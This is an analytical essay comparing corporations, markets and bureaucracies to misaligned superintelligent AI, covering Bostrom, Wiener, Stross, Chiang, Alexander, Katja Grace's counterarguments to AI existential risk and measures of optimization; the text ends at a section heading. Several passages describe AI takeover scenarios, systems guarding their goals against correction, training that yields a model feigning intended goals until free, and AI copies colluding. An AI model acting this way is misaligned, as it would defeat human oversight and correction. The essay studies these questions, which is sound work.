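# Corporations, markets and bureaucracies as optimizers that have not destroyed humanity

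## The comparison between corporations and artificial minds

Writers on artificial intelligence have long compared corporations, and sometimes markets and governments, with the powerful AI systems that many researchers fear. A large company pursues goals that may not be good for everyone else, draws on more knowledge than any one person has, and outlives the people who work for it. Some people take the comparison as a warning about companies. Others take it as a reason to worry less about AI, since humanity has survived alongside companies for centuries.

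### The terms

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He required an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it runs on a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, but he excluded corporations and the scientific community. Although they perform feats beyond any individual, he wrote, they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and they do worse than a single person in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

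*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) sets a lower bar by defining intelligence as the ability to solve previously unseen problems. On that definition, a corporation is an artificially intelligent entity. The two positions are compatible because such an entity can still fall well short of superintelligence. A good part of the argument is about how much that shortfall matters.

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from what people want or would want on reflection. This can happen without malice. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in designing a goal system. His example, now the standard one, is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence with that goal would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is deliberately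 silly, to show that a system could be very good at achieving its goal even if the goal is worthless.

The usual explanation for why such a machine would harm people who have nothing to do with paperclips is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a short version of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI catastrophe. The maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use for paperclips, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom made the related point that if a system's top goal is X, and rewriting itself to want Y would make X less likely, the system has a reason to keep its goal and to stop anyone else from changing it.

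A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Lawyers disagree about what this legal person is, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) sorts their theories. Aggregate theories treat the corporation as shorthand for a web of private agreements among people, while fiction and concession theories treat it as a creation of the state. Realist theories hold that it acquires its own interests and identity. The comparison with AI relies on something like the realist view, because a corporation that was only shorthand for a group of people could hardly have goals that diverge from theirs.

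In a market, many buyers and sellers trade at prices that no single person sets. A market has no charter or officers, and nobody can sue it. The economist Friedrich Hayek preferred the "spontaneous order" of markets to conscious plans because he thought markets could process more information than humans can. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) uses his view as the starting point for a thought experiment about machines. A bureaucracy is an organization that works through a hierarchy of offices, each with duties and written rules that stay the same whoever holds the post. Ministries, armies and the internal organizations of most large companies are bureaucracies.

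An optimizer is a system that reliably pushes the world toward a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points. The term covers both AI systems and institutions, and most of the writers discussed below assume that corporations are optimizers.

### From Wiener to Stross

The comparison is about as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He was answering Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed one of his books in *Le Monde* in 1948 and imagined a machine that would govern a state. Wiener thought the machine far too crude to take over by itself. He worried that a group of people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that politicians would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent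 as if they had been conceived mechanically.

Wiener then turned to fairy tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a sum of money, and his son's employer sends an agent with exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death in the factory. Wiener argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw, because it carries out wishes literally, while one that can learn is like the genie in the bottle, which need not decide as its owner would have. He extended both warnings to organizations that use people only as "cogs and levers and rods", arguing that it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood. He counted "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations" among such machines, and held that none of them would give the right answers to people who had asked the wrong questions.

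Wiener feared here that a badly chosen purpose would be faithfully carried out, which is close to what people now call misalignment. His list is also broader than those of most of his successors. It includes armies and government bureaus as well as companies, and he did not rank them.

Phil Goetz approached the comparison from engineering in *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, an older name for misaligned AI.) He considered AI designs that would use humans as components, each doing part of a task, and asked whether such a system would be less frightening, or less likely to develop goals that diverged from those of its members. His readers probably belonged to one already, he suggested, because corporations fit the description. He did not think corporations were well designed. In his view, they pass information down a hierarchy well but up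 it badly, and they are even worse at adding up small correlations in their members' beliefs, which reminded him of AI programs from the 1970s.

Goetz drew an odd but hopeful conclusion about AI. He observed that corporations differ from people in body and needs, yet come to value loyalty, alliances, status, resources, independence and power. He suggested that human values may therefore not be an accident of biology, and that anything of a certain intelligence in a competitive environment may arrive at them. He also tried to test the obvious alternative, that employees carry their own values into the firm. Suppose Joe works for Apple and wants more money for himself. If Joe were steering the company, Apple would pursue money for Joe, but it pursues money for Apple. Apple's goal has the same form as Joe's, except that "me" refers to the company.

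Readers who replied raised several objections. One pointed out that some people regard executive pay at American firms as evidence that Joe has been steering after all. Another noted that companies, unlike humans, merge and show no altruism toward one another. The most damaging objection was that power, resources and alliances are not distinctively human values but instrumental ones, useful to nearly any agent with nearly any goal. If that is right, Goetz had found evidence for instrumental convergence and mistaken it for evidence that machines would share our values, which makes his finding worrying rather than hopeful.

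Two other exchanges under the post recur in later discussion. In the first, one reader asked whether governments and some religions should also count, and another was amused that people of a certain political bent see a demonic agency in companies but never think to see one in the state. In the second, some readers objected that corporations cannot improve themselves at runaway speed, as an AI might. A defender suggested in reply that a present-day firm sent back to the 1950s, and limited to that era's technology, would rapidly outmaneuver its competitors by technique alone, so companies do improve how they work and even how they improve. On this view, a ten-year cycle is fast. Few of the others were persuaded. Goetz conceded that he had chosen the term UFAI more for its emotional force than for its accuracy.

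AI researchers have also made the comparison. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that corporations meet the leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation's knowledge is held partly in databases and memos but mostly in its members' heads. His best evidence that a large firm is distinct from the people in it is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. This could not have happened if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. Kuipers accepted that the episode can be described as office politics among senior managers, but held that office politics is how a corporation makes decisions, much as competing signals among neurons settle what a person does. He considered existing firms a more serious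 concern than robots because he thought competition gives companies a drive to survive, while a robot, as a designed artifact, might or might not have one.

The phrase most people remember, "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations", comes from *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2017), a keynote speech that the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross gave at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Stross said these AIs arrived no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844. In 1844 the British Parliament passed an act that let people pay a fee to register a company as a legal person separate from its owners. Stross described companies as hives in which employees stay only while they can do their assigned tasks and can be replaced like cells in a body. Even chief executives lose their jobs if they damage the firm.

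Stross then applied the vocabulary of AI risk to companies. He said Elon Musk feared the paperclip maximizer without noticing that his own companies were maximizers too. He described Tesla as a maximizer of batteries and SpaceX as a maximizer of payload in orbit, both designed, underneath, to maximize the return to shareholders. Companies with different products are all subject to instrumental convergence, because any company that doesn't bring in revenue will go bust or be taken over by a larger one. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their stated goal, but sometimes they try to change the law so that money flows to them anyway.

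Stross is somewhat inconsistent about revenue, calling it both a company's hidden final goal and a means it needs for whatever its goal is. Only the second is instrumental convergence, and it is the weaker criticism, because a brewery that must make money in order to brew is still trying to brew. Stross also noted that real companies, unlike the maximizer in Bostrom's thought experiment, have several agendas at once, including the stated product, profit, expansion, and the wishes of whoever is currently in charge. Having several goals and new leadership every few years makes a company less alarming than Bostrom's maximizer.

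Stross wanted the history of companies as a guide to what fast, data-driven software would do to society. He doubted that human-like AI was coming soon, but he was not using the comparison to dismiss worries about technology. Boing Boing (2017) interpreted the speech more sharply, as a claim that business leaders project onto computers their fear of the companies they nominally run. That interpretation owes at least as much to Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, who had published an essay on the subject the same month.

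### Chiang and Alexander

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this scenario absurd, but many technologists believe it. He suggested that this is because they already know entities that behave this way. In his account, technology startups pursue growth single-mindedly and would wipe out their competitors if they could. He described the superintelligence that Silicon Valley imagines as "no-holds-barred capitalism".

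The essay centers on insight, in the psychologist's sense of recognizing one's own condition. Chiang had found it strange that the AIs in these stories could solve problems beyond any human yet never asked whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations are machines without insight. The people who run them presumably have it, but under capitalism they are not rewarded for using it, and they learn to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. He concluded that the billionaires had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

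Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, responded in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the likeness and thought it could be extended. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and future AIs may join this class of non-human optimizers. Such systems can contain knowledge of what people value without acting on it. Facebook, he wrote, "knows" that people enjoy offline friendships, because it consists of humans who know this, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge.

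Alexander did not accept that the likeness made the idea of superintelligence absurd. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because the same physical process drives both, but it would be bizarre to argue that stars are therefore the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one on Earth. When two things work alike, the existence of one is, if anything, evidence that the other is possible. He was equally critical of the claim that the worry about superintelligence is psychological projection. Anyone can find a resemblance between a scientist's life and the scientist's theory, and he produced several, including one in which Watson and Crick imagined two intertwined molecules because they had worked so closely together. The claim was also about the wrong people, since Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky had raised the worry before technology billionaires took it up.

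Some of Alexander's own readers thought he had misunderstood Chiang's argument. The commenter komponisto restated it as "Capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons tech billionaires think AI is dangerous." This restatement does not deny that AI is dangerous. It would imply that only to someone who thought capitalism harmless, and Chiang thinks the opposite. Another commenter, danielsodash, thought Chiang was using Musk's fear of AI to examine capitalism, and proposed worrying about both. A third, yodelyak, argued that the firms most likely to build a dangerous AI are companies that aim at money, so making companies less single-minded is one way to reduce the risk from AI.

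Chiang's essay partly supports both sides. Most of it is about companies, and it ends with a plea that they rethink how they practice capitalism. But Chiang also writes that the doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, need not "reflect a real threat", and he has kept to that view. He told Billy Perrigo of TIME that it was "jarring" to hear people discuss self-improving, superintelligent computers as something that is going to happen. So Alexander was right about what Chiang believes, and the commenters were right that this belief does not rest on the comparison with companies.

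The support comes from two other places in the essay. The first is Chiang's claim that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine it taking almost any form, such as a benevolent genie or a recluse who proves theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that if a billion forms are equally likely, it takes a lack of imagination to suppose that most of them are safe to live beside. The second is the argument from insight, but the comparison with corporations works against Chiang here. He expects a truly intelligent machine to step back and reconsider its goal, yet his own example of a machine without insight is a corporation, whose managers are all capable of insight. If a system built from reflective people can fail to reflect, a system with clever parts is not necessarily wise. And a machine that did reflect would judge its plan by the goals it already had, which in the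 strawberry case means by the number of strawberries.

### Three conclusions from one comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment, has observed that people who accept the comparison draw one of three conclusions, mostly along political lines. Some think corporations are the real danger and should be controlled much more tightly, or even abolished. Others reply that corporations helped bring about the enormous growth in wealth and well-being of the last two centuries with fairly minor side effects, and that if this is what misaligned superintelligence does, AI is nothing to fear. A third group notes that societies control companies well enough to benefit from them, and hopes to learn from that how to control AI.

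Chiang and Kuipers both see corporations as the danger, though Kuipers has more hope of reform. Kuipers thought that humans faced subjugation by companies, as chickens and dairy cows do by humans, rather than extinction. Whatever the merits of this view, we can learn little about AI from it, because a misaligned superintelligence could be worse than companies even if they are as harmful as their critics believe.

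The history of regulation gives some support to the hope of learning from corporate control. Stross credited regulation with making cars far safer than they were in the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional. He also described how regulation fails when an industry's own people come to staff the regulator or when technology changes faster than the rules. Miles, responding to people with this hope in particular, argued that companies are superintelligent in some respects and below human level in others, based partly on a model of how much a team can outperform its members. Chesterman points out a legal difficulty, which is that a corporation's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who made it. If the law made a self-driving car a legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should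 pay the damages, but the car owns nothing. Chesterman was writing about legal personality and not about catastrophe, but his example shows that the tools for governing companies depend on the people and property behind them.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes the fullest case for the reassuring conclusion. The essay grants that corporations are sociopaths and have done great damage, but argues that they have also been a great force for good and mostly obey the law. It expects the first superintelligent machines to be expensive to run, so they will have to earn money by selling people things they want. A world of machine-run companies would thus be much like the present one, with better goods and more leisure. The essay expects superintelligence to be far more hazardous in the hands of governments, because governments make their own laws and compete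 by force. This implies that companies are tolerable because they face laws they did not write and customers who can refuse to pay, so their record offers no reassurance about a machine that could escape both. Even for companies, the essay claims only that the machines will have a motive to cater to humans "at least for a while".

As a forecast, the reassurance is therefore only as sound as the assumption that those conditions will last. It has more force as a test of the argument that AI will cause catastrophe. The AI researcher Katja Grace uses it this way, arguing that if powerful optimizers with the wrong goals reliably bring disaster, people who expect catastrophe have to explain why corporations have not caused one.

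## The charge that the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Scott Alexander gives an example in the Slate Star Codex post *Proving Too Much* (2013). Someone tells you that you can't be an atheist because you can't disprove the existence of God. You reply that you can't disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot either. Alexander likes the tactic because it lets you reject a complicated argument in seconds, without working out which of its assumptions is wrong.

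The objection is quick to make, but as one of Alexander's readers pointed out, it shows that an argument has a flaw without showing where. It also doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since God may exist even if one argument for God's existence fails. Another reader noted that every such objection relies on an analogy between two cases, and people who disagree about the argument will often disagree about the analogy too.

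Moti Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, separates three things a critic might mean by this charge. One of his examples is Anselm's argument that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, that existing is greater than not existing, and that God therefore exists. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. A critic who thinks the reasoning is valid should conclude from the island example that one of Anselm's premises is false, while one who accepts the premises should conclude that the reasoning is invalid. A weaker charge is that the premises give the conclusion some support but don't settle it.

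The weaker reading best suits the argument about AI, because that argument's premises concern what is likely, and one counterexample can't refute a claim of that kind. Alexander's readers discussed a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. The father hasn't proved his claim, but the boyfriend's being a criminal is still some evidence for it if criminals are bad influences more often than other people are. Someone who expects AI catastrophe could likewise call corporations an exception to a sound general rule. But there have been a great many corporations, none of which has wiped out humanity, and they make up most of the evidence anyone has about the rule.

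A person can answer this kind of objection in three ways. The believer in the Bigfoot example could give up a premise and admit that people may disbelieve things they can't disprove. He could accept the unwelcome conclusion and say that nobody is entitled to disbelieve in Bigfoot. Or he could name a difference between the cases, for example that Bigfoot would leave hair and footprints that people could test, while God might not.

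Naming a difference between the two cases usually means changing the argument. Another exchange among Alexander's readers began with the claim that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. An opponent could object that marriage would then be wrong too, because domestic violence exists. The obvious difference is that people can leave a violent marriage, while slaves could not leave their masters. But then the beatings were never the whole reason, and the argument should have been that slavery traps people in a place where others may beat them. This argument is better than the original and adds a premise about escape. Katja Grace wants people who expect AI catastrophe to repair their argument in the same way.

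### Putting corporations into the argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out the argument for expecting AI to cause catastrophe in order to look for gaps in it. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) Most of her objections are to individual premises, but the last, about corporations, is to the whole argument.

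Her first premise is that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. She gives three reasons to expect goals. Goal-directed systems are useful because you can give one an objective and let it work out the strategy. Machine learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a program until its behavior scores well, may produce goal-directed systems even if nobody intends it. And "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples can trade in circles without gaining anything, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

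The second premise is that these systems will probably have goals that, if achieved, would be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify what humans want, and a system whose goals diverge from ours will tend to compete with us for control of everything. Goals that are both useful and safe are therefore hard to find, but it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later. Even if people settled on a good goal, they would have no reliable way to give it to a machine, because there are theoretical reasons to expect training to instill a different one.

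The third premise is that if most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, the future will very probably be bad. One system might destroy humanity quickly by inventing powerful technology or repeatedly improving itself. Or many systems might gradually take control, because their greater intelligence gives them more power and resources than humans can get.

Grace then rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Much of the first premise still applies. Shareholders can give a company an objective and leave the strategy to its managers, and a company whose departments work against each other has a reason to fix the conflict. The line about machine learning makes no sense for a company, and Grace leaves it in, remarking that a couple of pieces don't carry over but don't seem essential. She is right about this premise, because one can believe that companies pursue profit without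 a theory of training.

The second premise applies to corporations almost word for word, because Grace's example of a dangerous goal for an AI is maximizing a company's revenue. Such an AI would serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The same description fits a corporation with that goal, and its founders are no better able than programmers to write down everything humans care about.

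The argument loses its part about training when it is applied to companies, and this matters more than Grace allows. Elsewhere in the post she describes an accident in which training produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. Companies also drift from their founders' purposes, but usually toward familiar human aims such as profit, growth or the comfort of their managers. Someone who thinks the main danger of AI lies in accidents of training can therefore point to a difference between AI and companies. But they would have to give up some of the other support for the premise that AI will have bad goals, because Grace lists the hazards of training as one of several reasons to expect such goals, and the rest apply to companies too.

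The third premise is harder to believe of companies. Large firms have more knowledge and money than any individual, so they could conceivably crowd everyone else out gradually, but hardly anyone thinks that a firm is about to destroy humanity quickly. Grace comments that the finished argument points to real problems with corporations, though people don't generally consider those problems "existentially deadly".

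She anticipates the obvious replies. Perhaps corporations don't destroy the world because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. She doesn't dispute any of this, but concludes that, if so, "the original argument needs to make reference to these things". The argument about AI therefore needs the premise that AI will lack whatever saves us from corporations.

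Each new premise needs its own defense. If companies are safe because they don't pursue their goals consistently, then the argument requires AI systems that do, and Grace gives reasons to doubt that people will want them. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may have the same preference. She imagines a system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way.

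If companies are safe because they aren't smart enough, then "somewhat more capable than the most capable human" is too low a bar, since large firms already well exceed it in many kinds of work. The argument would have to be about systems that outperform big organized groups of people. Grace observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician of exceptional ability. A machine a little smarter than von Neumann would not obviously have changed that. The premise about human components looks easier to defend, because an AI system doesn't consist of people. But it might still depend on people for property, legal rights and access to positions of power, and Grace thinks people may choose to withhold these.

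She still doesn't dismiss the danger. She guesses, before carefully reviewing other people's arguments, that enough of the open questions might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern". But she doesn't see how anyone could come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her position is consistent, because a person can find an argument incomplete, think the missing premises may well be true, and worry in proportion.

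### Organizations and versatility

Other participants in the debate had made a similar substitution before Grace, using organizations in general, by which they meant any group of people who coordinate with each other, along with the computers they use. They started from the "intelligence explosion" argument, in which a machine somewhat smarter than people makes itself smarter still, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Organizations seem to fit this description. Economists routinely model them as having preferences. They hire analysts, buy computing power and pay for AI research, all of which makes them better at achieving their goals. So if smart, self-improving systems with unfriendly goals threaten humanity, organizations already pose that threat.

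People who reasoned this way accepted the unwelcome conclusion rather than trying to refute the argument about AI, and thought that organizations deserved more of the worry than future machines did. This response still has supporters. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list that Grace wrote with Nathan Young in 2024, includes the corporation objection and repeats that "we need an explanation" of why corporations are not an existential risk. A reader who commented on the list thought no explanation was necessary, because it seemed obvious that some corporations could pose such a risk if left unchecked, and arguable, given concern about the climate, that they already do. When asked how probable doom from corporations was, the reader declined to give a number.

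If companies are safe only because something checks them, as the words "if left unchecked" suggest, then the reader has identified a difference between companies and AI, and Grace can ask whether the same checks will work on AI. Only someone who thinks companies are already on course to destroy humanity fully accepts the conclusion. A few people think this, but most people who worry about AI do not, so they cannot use this response.

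The usual reply to the argument about organizations was that they are less versatile than people, which was also one of Bostrom's reasons for not counting corporations as superintelligences. An oil company drills wells far better than any individual could, but organizations are not usually the best composers or novelists. They also share the limits of their members, whose brains have to fit inside a skull, while an AI could fill a warehouse.

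Defenders of the comparison answered both points. They argued that only skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, since an organization with no interest in music loses nothing by being bad at it. They also said that many organizations already own warehouses full of computers. The first answer seems to be the right way to measure danger, since a system that could take over the world would be no safer for being bad at writing novels. Versatility is a real difference between organizations and the machines people fear, and anyone can add it to the argument as a premise. But it explains our survival only if organizations lack some skill needed to take control. The examples in the reply don't identify one, and companies already employ strategists, engineers, lawyers and lobbyists.

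The change accomplishes little by itself, as a later version of the three-premise case shows. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), with Grace as its main author, builds versatility into its definition of superhuman AI, which must equal or surpass every human at nearly all tasks and do some of them much better. Its first premise is also more modest than before, requiring only that some superhuman systems have goals. But the objection about corporations remains, as the last of seven open questions.

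The 2024 version describes what happens by default, if nobody takes further special action to reduce the risk, and this assumption could distinguish AI from corporations. Corporations have never operated by default in this sense, because governments have passed laws about them for as long as they have existed. One could therefore say that the history of companies shows what happens with powerful optimizers under supervision, whereas the argument concerns unsupervised ones. This is a fair point, but its force is limited because legislators did not write company law to prevent human extinction, and ordinary law would also apply to the owners of AI systems without any special action.

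### Systems that keep growing

Some defenders of the case for AI risk have answered Grace by restating that case. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity, so the case no longer depends on what a somewhat superhuman system could do. They also drop most of the theory about goals and count a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever goes on inside it. The system can include a human who carries out an AI's plans.

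People would keep building more capable AI partly because they want things that are very hard to achieve, such as the prevention of all diseases. Competition also makes ordinary objectives harder over time. An AI that places political advertisements might be good enough to win an election and still be harmless, but once the other party has one too, winning takes a better one. At some point people will ask for things that all of humanity currently can't do, and a system that reliably delivers them must find methods that no human has found. The defenders expect most such methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people, and they don't think anyone yet knows how to rule those steps out.

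The defenders say corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company is made up of a fairly small share of the world's people, who only partly agree about what they want and are hard to coordinate, so it can't keep increasing its abilities the way an AI developer can. The defenders do think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but much more slowly than progress in AI would, if at all.

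This is a proper answer to Grace. The defenders identify a limit on corporations, explain why it exists, and add the premise that AI lacks it. In doing so, they also concede that she was right about the version she criticized. They describe their own version as only slightly different, but their conclusion depends mostly on the difference. The danger now comes from unlimited growth rather than from bad goals combined with intelligence slightly above the human level, so a reader who doubts the growth has no reason to accept the conclusion.

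The answer also applies less widely than it seems to. A company may employ a small share of humanity, but a large state governs hundreds of millions of people and a market can include nearly everyone, so only the point about coordination applies to large states and markets.

A further objection is that the restated case also proves too much. For much of history a trained soldier was only slightly more capable than a civilian. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made a single soldier far more dangerous, and even in the sixteenth century the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with just 168 men. By the same reasoning, one soldier should eventually be powerful enough to take over the world if this trend continues. Yet no soldier today could take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. Soldiers who plan a coup need comrades, and they have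 trouble trusting people who are willing to break their promises to the state. Similarly, the ability an AI system needs to overpower humanity will rise as people gain experience with AI and use some systems to monitor others.

Defenders reply that AI will probably improve much faster than people's skill at managing it, and that AI systems, especially copies of the same one, may cooperate more easily than human conspirators do. Even without a conspiracy, they add, people might own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. These replies are reasonable, but they add new premises about relative speed and about cooperation among machines. The restated argument handles the example of corporations fairly easily. It has more trouble with soldiers, because soldiers are restrained by other soldiers, whose power grows at the same rate.

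### Precedent and harmlessness

Yudkowsky's answer is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, an online reference site that covers AI alignment. Most of the page lists differences in ability, such as a machine's capacity to think faster than people and to run many copies of itself. It ends by naming the mistakes people make when they argue from corporations to superintelligence despite those differences.

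One is the noncentral fallacy, which consists of treating an atypical member of a category as if it were typical. The standard example is calling Martin Luther King a criminal, which is technically true but invites people to feel about him as they feel about burglars. Calling corporations superintelligences would work the same way in reverse, by making superintelligence seem familiar. Another is "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the category of past cases that favors its own forecast and refuses to discuss the matter in any other terms. The page also uses the term "derailing" for saying that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable.

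The accusation most relevant to Grace is "precedented, therefore harmless", from Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy*. Yudkowsky wrote the article in 2017 about arguments that would equally show an exploding star to be safe. In his example, someone points out that thermonuclear weapons already produce enormous heat by fusing light elements, and that society has managed to regulate them and keep them away from terrorists. The person concludes that society should therefore be able to manage a supernova. Weapons and supernovae can be placed on the same scale of heat, but methods that work for weapons may not work for a supernova.

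Yudkowsky answers one charge of proving too much with another. Grace says that the case against AI would apply equally to corporations, which are tolerable. Yudkowsky replies that if the example of corporations were reassuring about AI, it would be just as reassuring about supernovas, which would be a mistake. Both can be right, because they are criticizing different inferences. The safety of corporations so far is not enough to show that superintelligence is safe, though the people in the previous section who found the comparison reassuring sometimes came close to concluding that it is. Grace doesn't draw that conclusion, but asks what the relevant difference is and says that whoever knows should put it in the argument.

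The answer is easy for supernovas because physicists can calculate how much energy one releases and what that would do to the Earth. Nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligence. The two sides disagree about how far it would exceed a large organization and whether that would be enough to overpower everyone else. The page's accusations apply only "to the extent one credits the dissimilarities above as relevant", so a reader who doubts the dissimilarities commits no fallacy by taking corporations seriously as evidence.

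So the fallacies by themselves don't meet Grace's demand. The list of differences can, because each item could be added to her three premises and then supported. One item is less helpful than the others because it assumes part of what the argument sets out to prove. It says that a paperclip maximizer actually aims to kill all its opponents and turn everything within reach into paperclips, whereas even a tobacco company's employees might balk at becoming paperclips themselves. The imaginary machine has those goals by definition, but the second premise is supposed to establish whether real AI systems would have goals of that kind.

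## What optimization means, and whether corporations and markets do it

Grace and her critics both assume that corporations optimize, but they disagree about how strongly. A loose definition of an optimizer makes this hard to judge, because how narrow a set of outcomes it must reach, and how reliably, are matters of degree. Two writers on AI have tried to define optimization exactly, one by how unlikely a system's results are and the other by whether the system recovers after a disturbance.

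### Bits and basins

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) ranks all N possible outcomes by how much a system prefers them, then counts the n outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached. The fraction n/N is the chance that a random draw would have done at least as well. This chance is extremely small for most interesting systems, so Yudkowsky takes the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal, log₂(N/n), and calls the result optimization power, measured in bits.

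Suppose a bakery has ten yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to open on Sundays and whether to sell coffee. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If the bakery settles on the fourth most profitable, a random choice would do as well or better only one time in 256, so the bakery scores 8 bits. The best combination scores 10 bits and the worst scores zero. The score depends on whose ranking we use. If 512 of the combinations are at least as good for the customers' health as the one the bakery chose, the same choice scores 8 bits for profit and 1 bit for health.

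Nobody can do this calculation for a real company. Yudkowsky accepts that it can't be done for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to think with. Even so, anyone who applies it to a company needs to know how the company ranks possible outcomes. That ranking can't simply be inferred from the results, because then whatever the company did would count as what it wanted, and every company would get a perfect score.

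Yudkowsky's safeguard is to accept an explanation in terms of goals only if it lets you predict more than it takes to state. If thirty coin flips land in some jumbled order, you could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that order, but describing the goal takes as long as writing down the order, so you have gained nothing. The goal of profit passes this test for most large firms. When a government taxes one kind of packaging, hardly anyone can predict which redesign a drinks company will choose, but the company will probably look for a way to pay less of the tax.

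How optimized a company looks depends on what it is compared with. Even a failing shop is highly optimized next to a random heap of its own bricks and stock. Yudkowsky points out that people usually start counting from whatever they would find obvious themselves, so they give a machine no credit for doing easy things. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous forgotten bank account and can then bring about things that Einstein could not, without being any cleverer. This complicates the assessment of corporations, since a large firm gets much of what it gets by paying for it. Yudkowsky used "intelligence" to mean "efficient cross-domain optimization", or hitting small targets in many different fields without using many resources, rather than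 the raw number of bits.

The bit measure never became standard. Fifteen years later, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing candidates in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoping that optimization might one day have a measure as settled as Claude Shannon's measure of information.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without using a ranking. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Flint imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they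 all come to rest. Neither is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't return water that has spilled.

Many simple things pass this test. A tree grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and often sprouts again if someone cuts it down at the base. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes. Flint thinks the ball optimizes only weakly, because a small fence would stop it. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence.

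Flint also does not try to identify which part of a system does the optimizing. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is therefore a money-making device, much as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Goetz and Kuipers both wanted to show that Apple was an agent distinct from the people running it. That distinction matters less on Flint's account, because Apple's staff, suppliers and customers belong to one system, and the test is whether that system keeps heading for the same results when somebody leaves.

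He does think systems differ in how easily someone can redirect them to a new target. A few changes to a robot's memory will make it carry a vase to a different room just as reliably, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different valley. A tree is in between, because you would have to alter the DNA in all of its cells to change the shape of its leaves.

### How closely companies maximize profit

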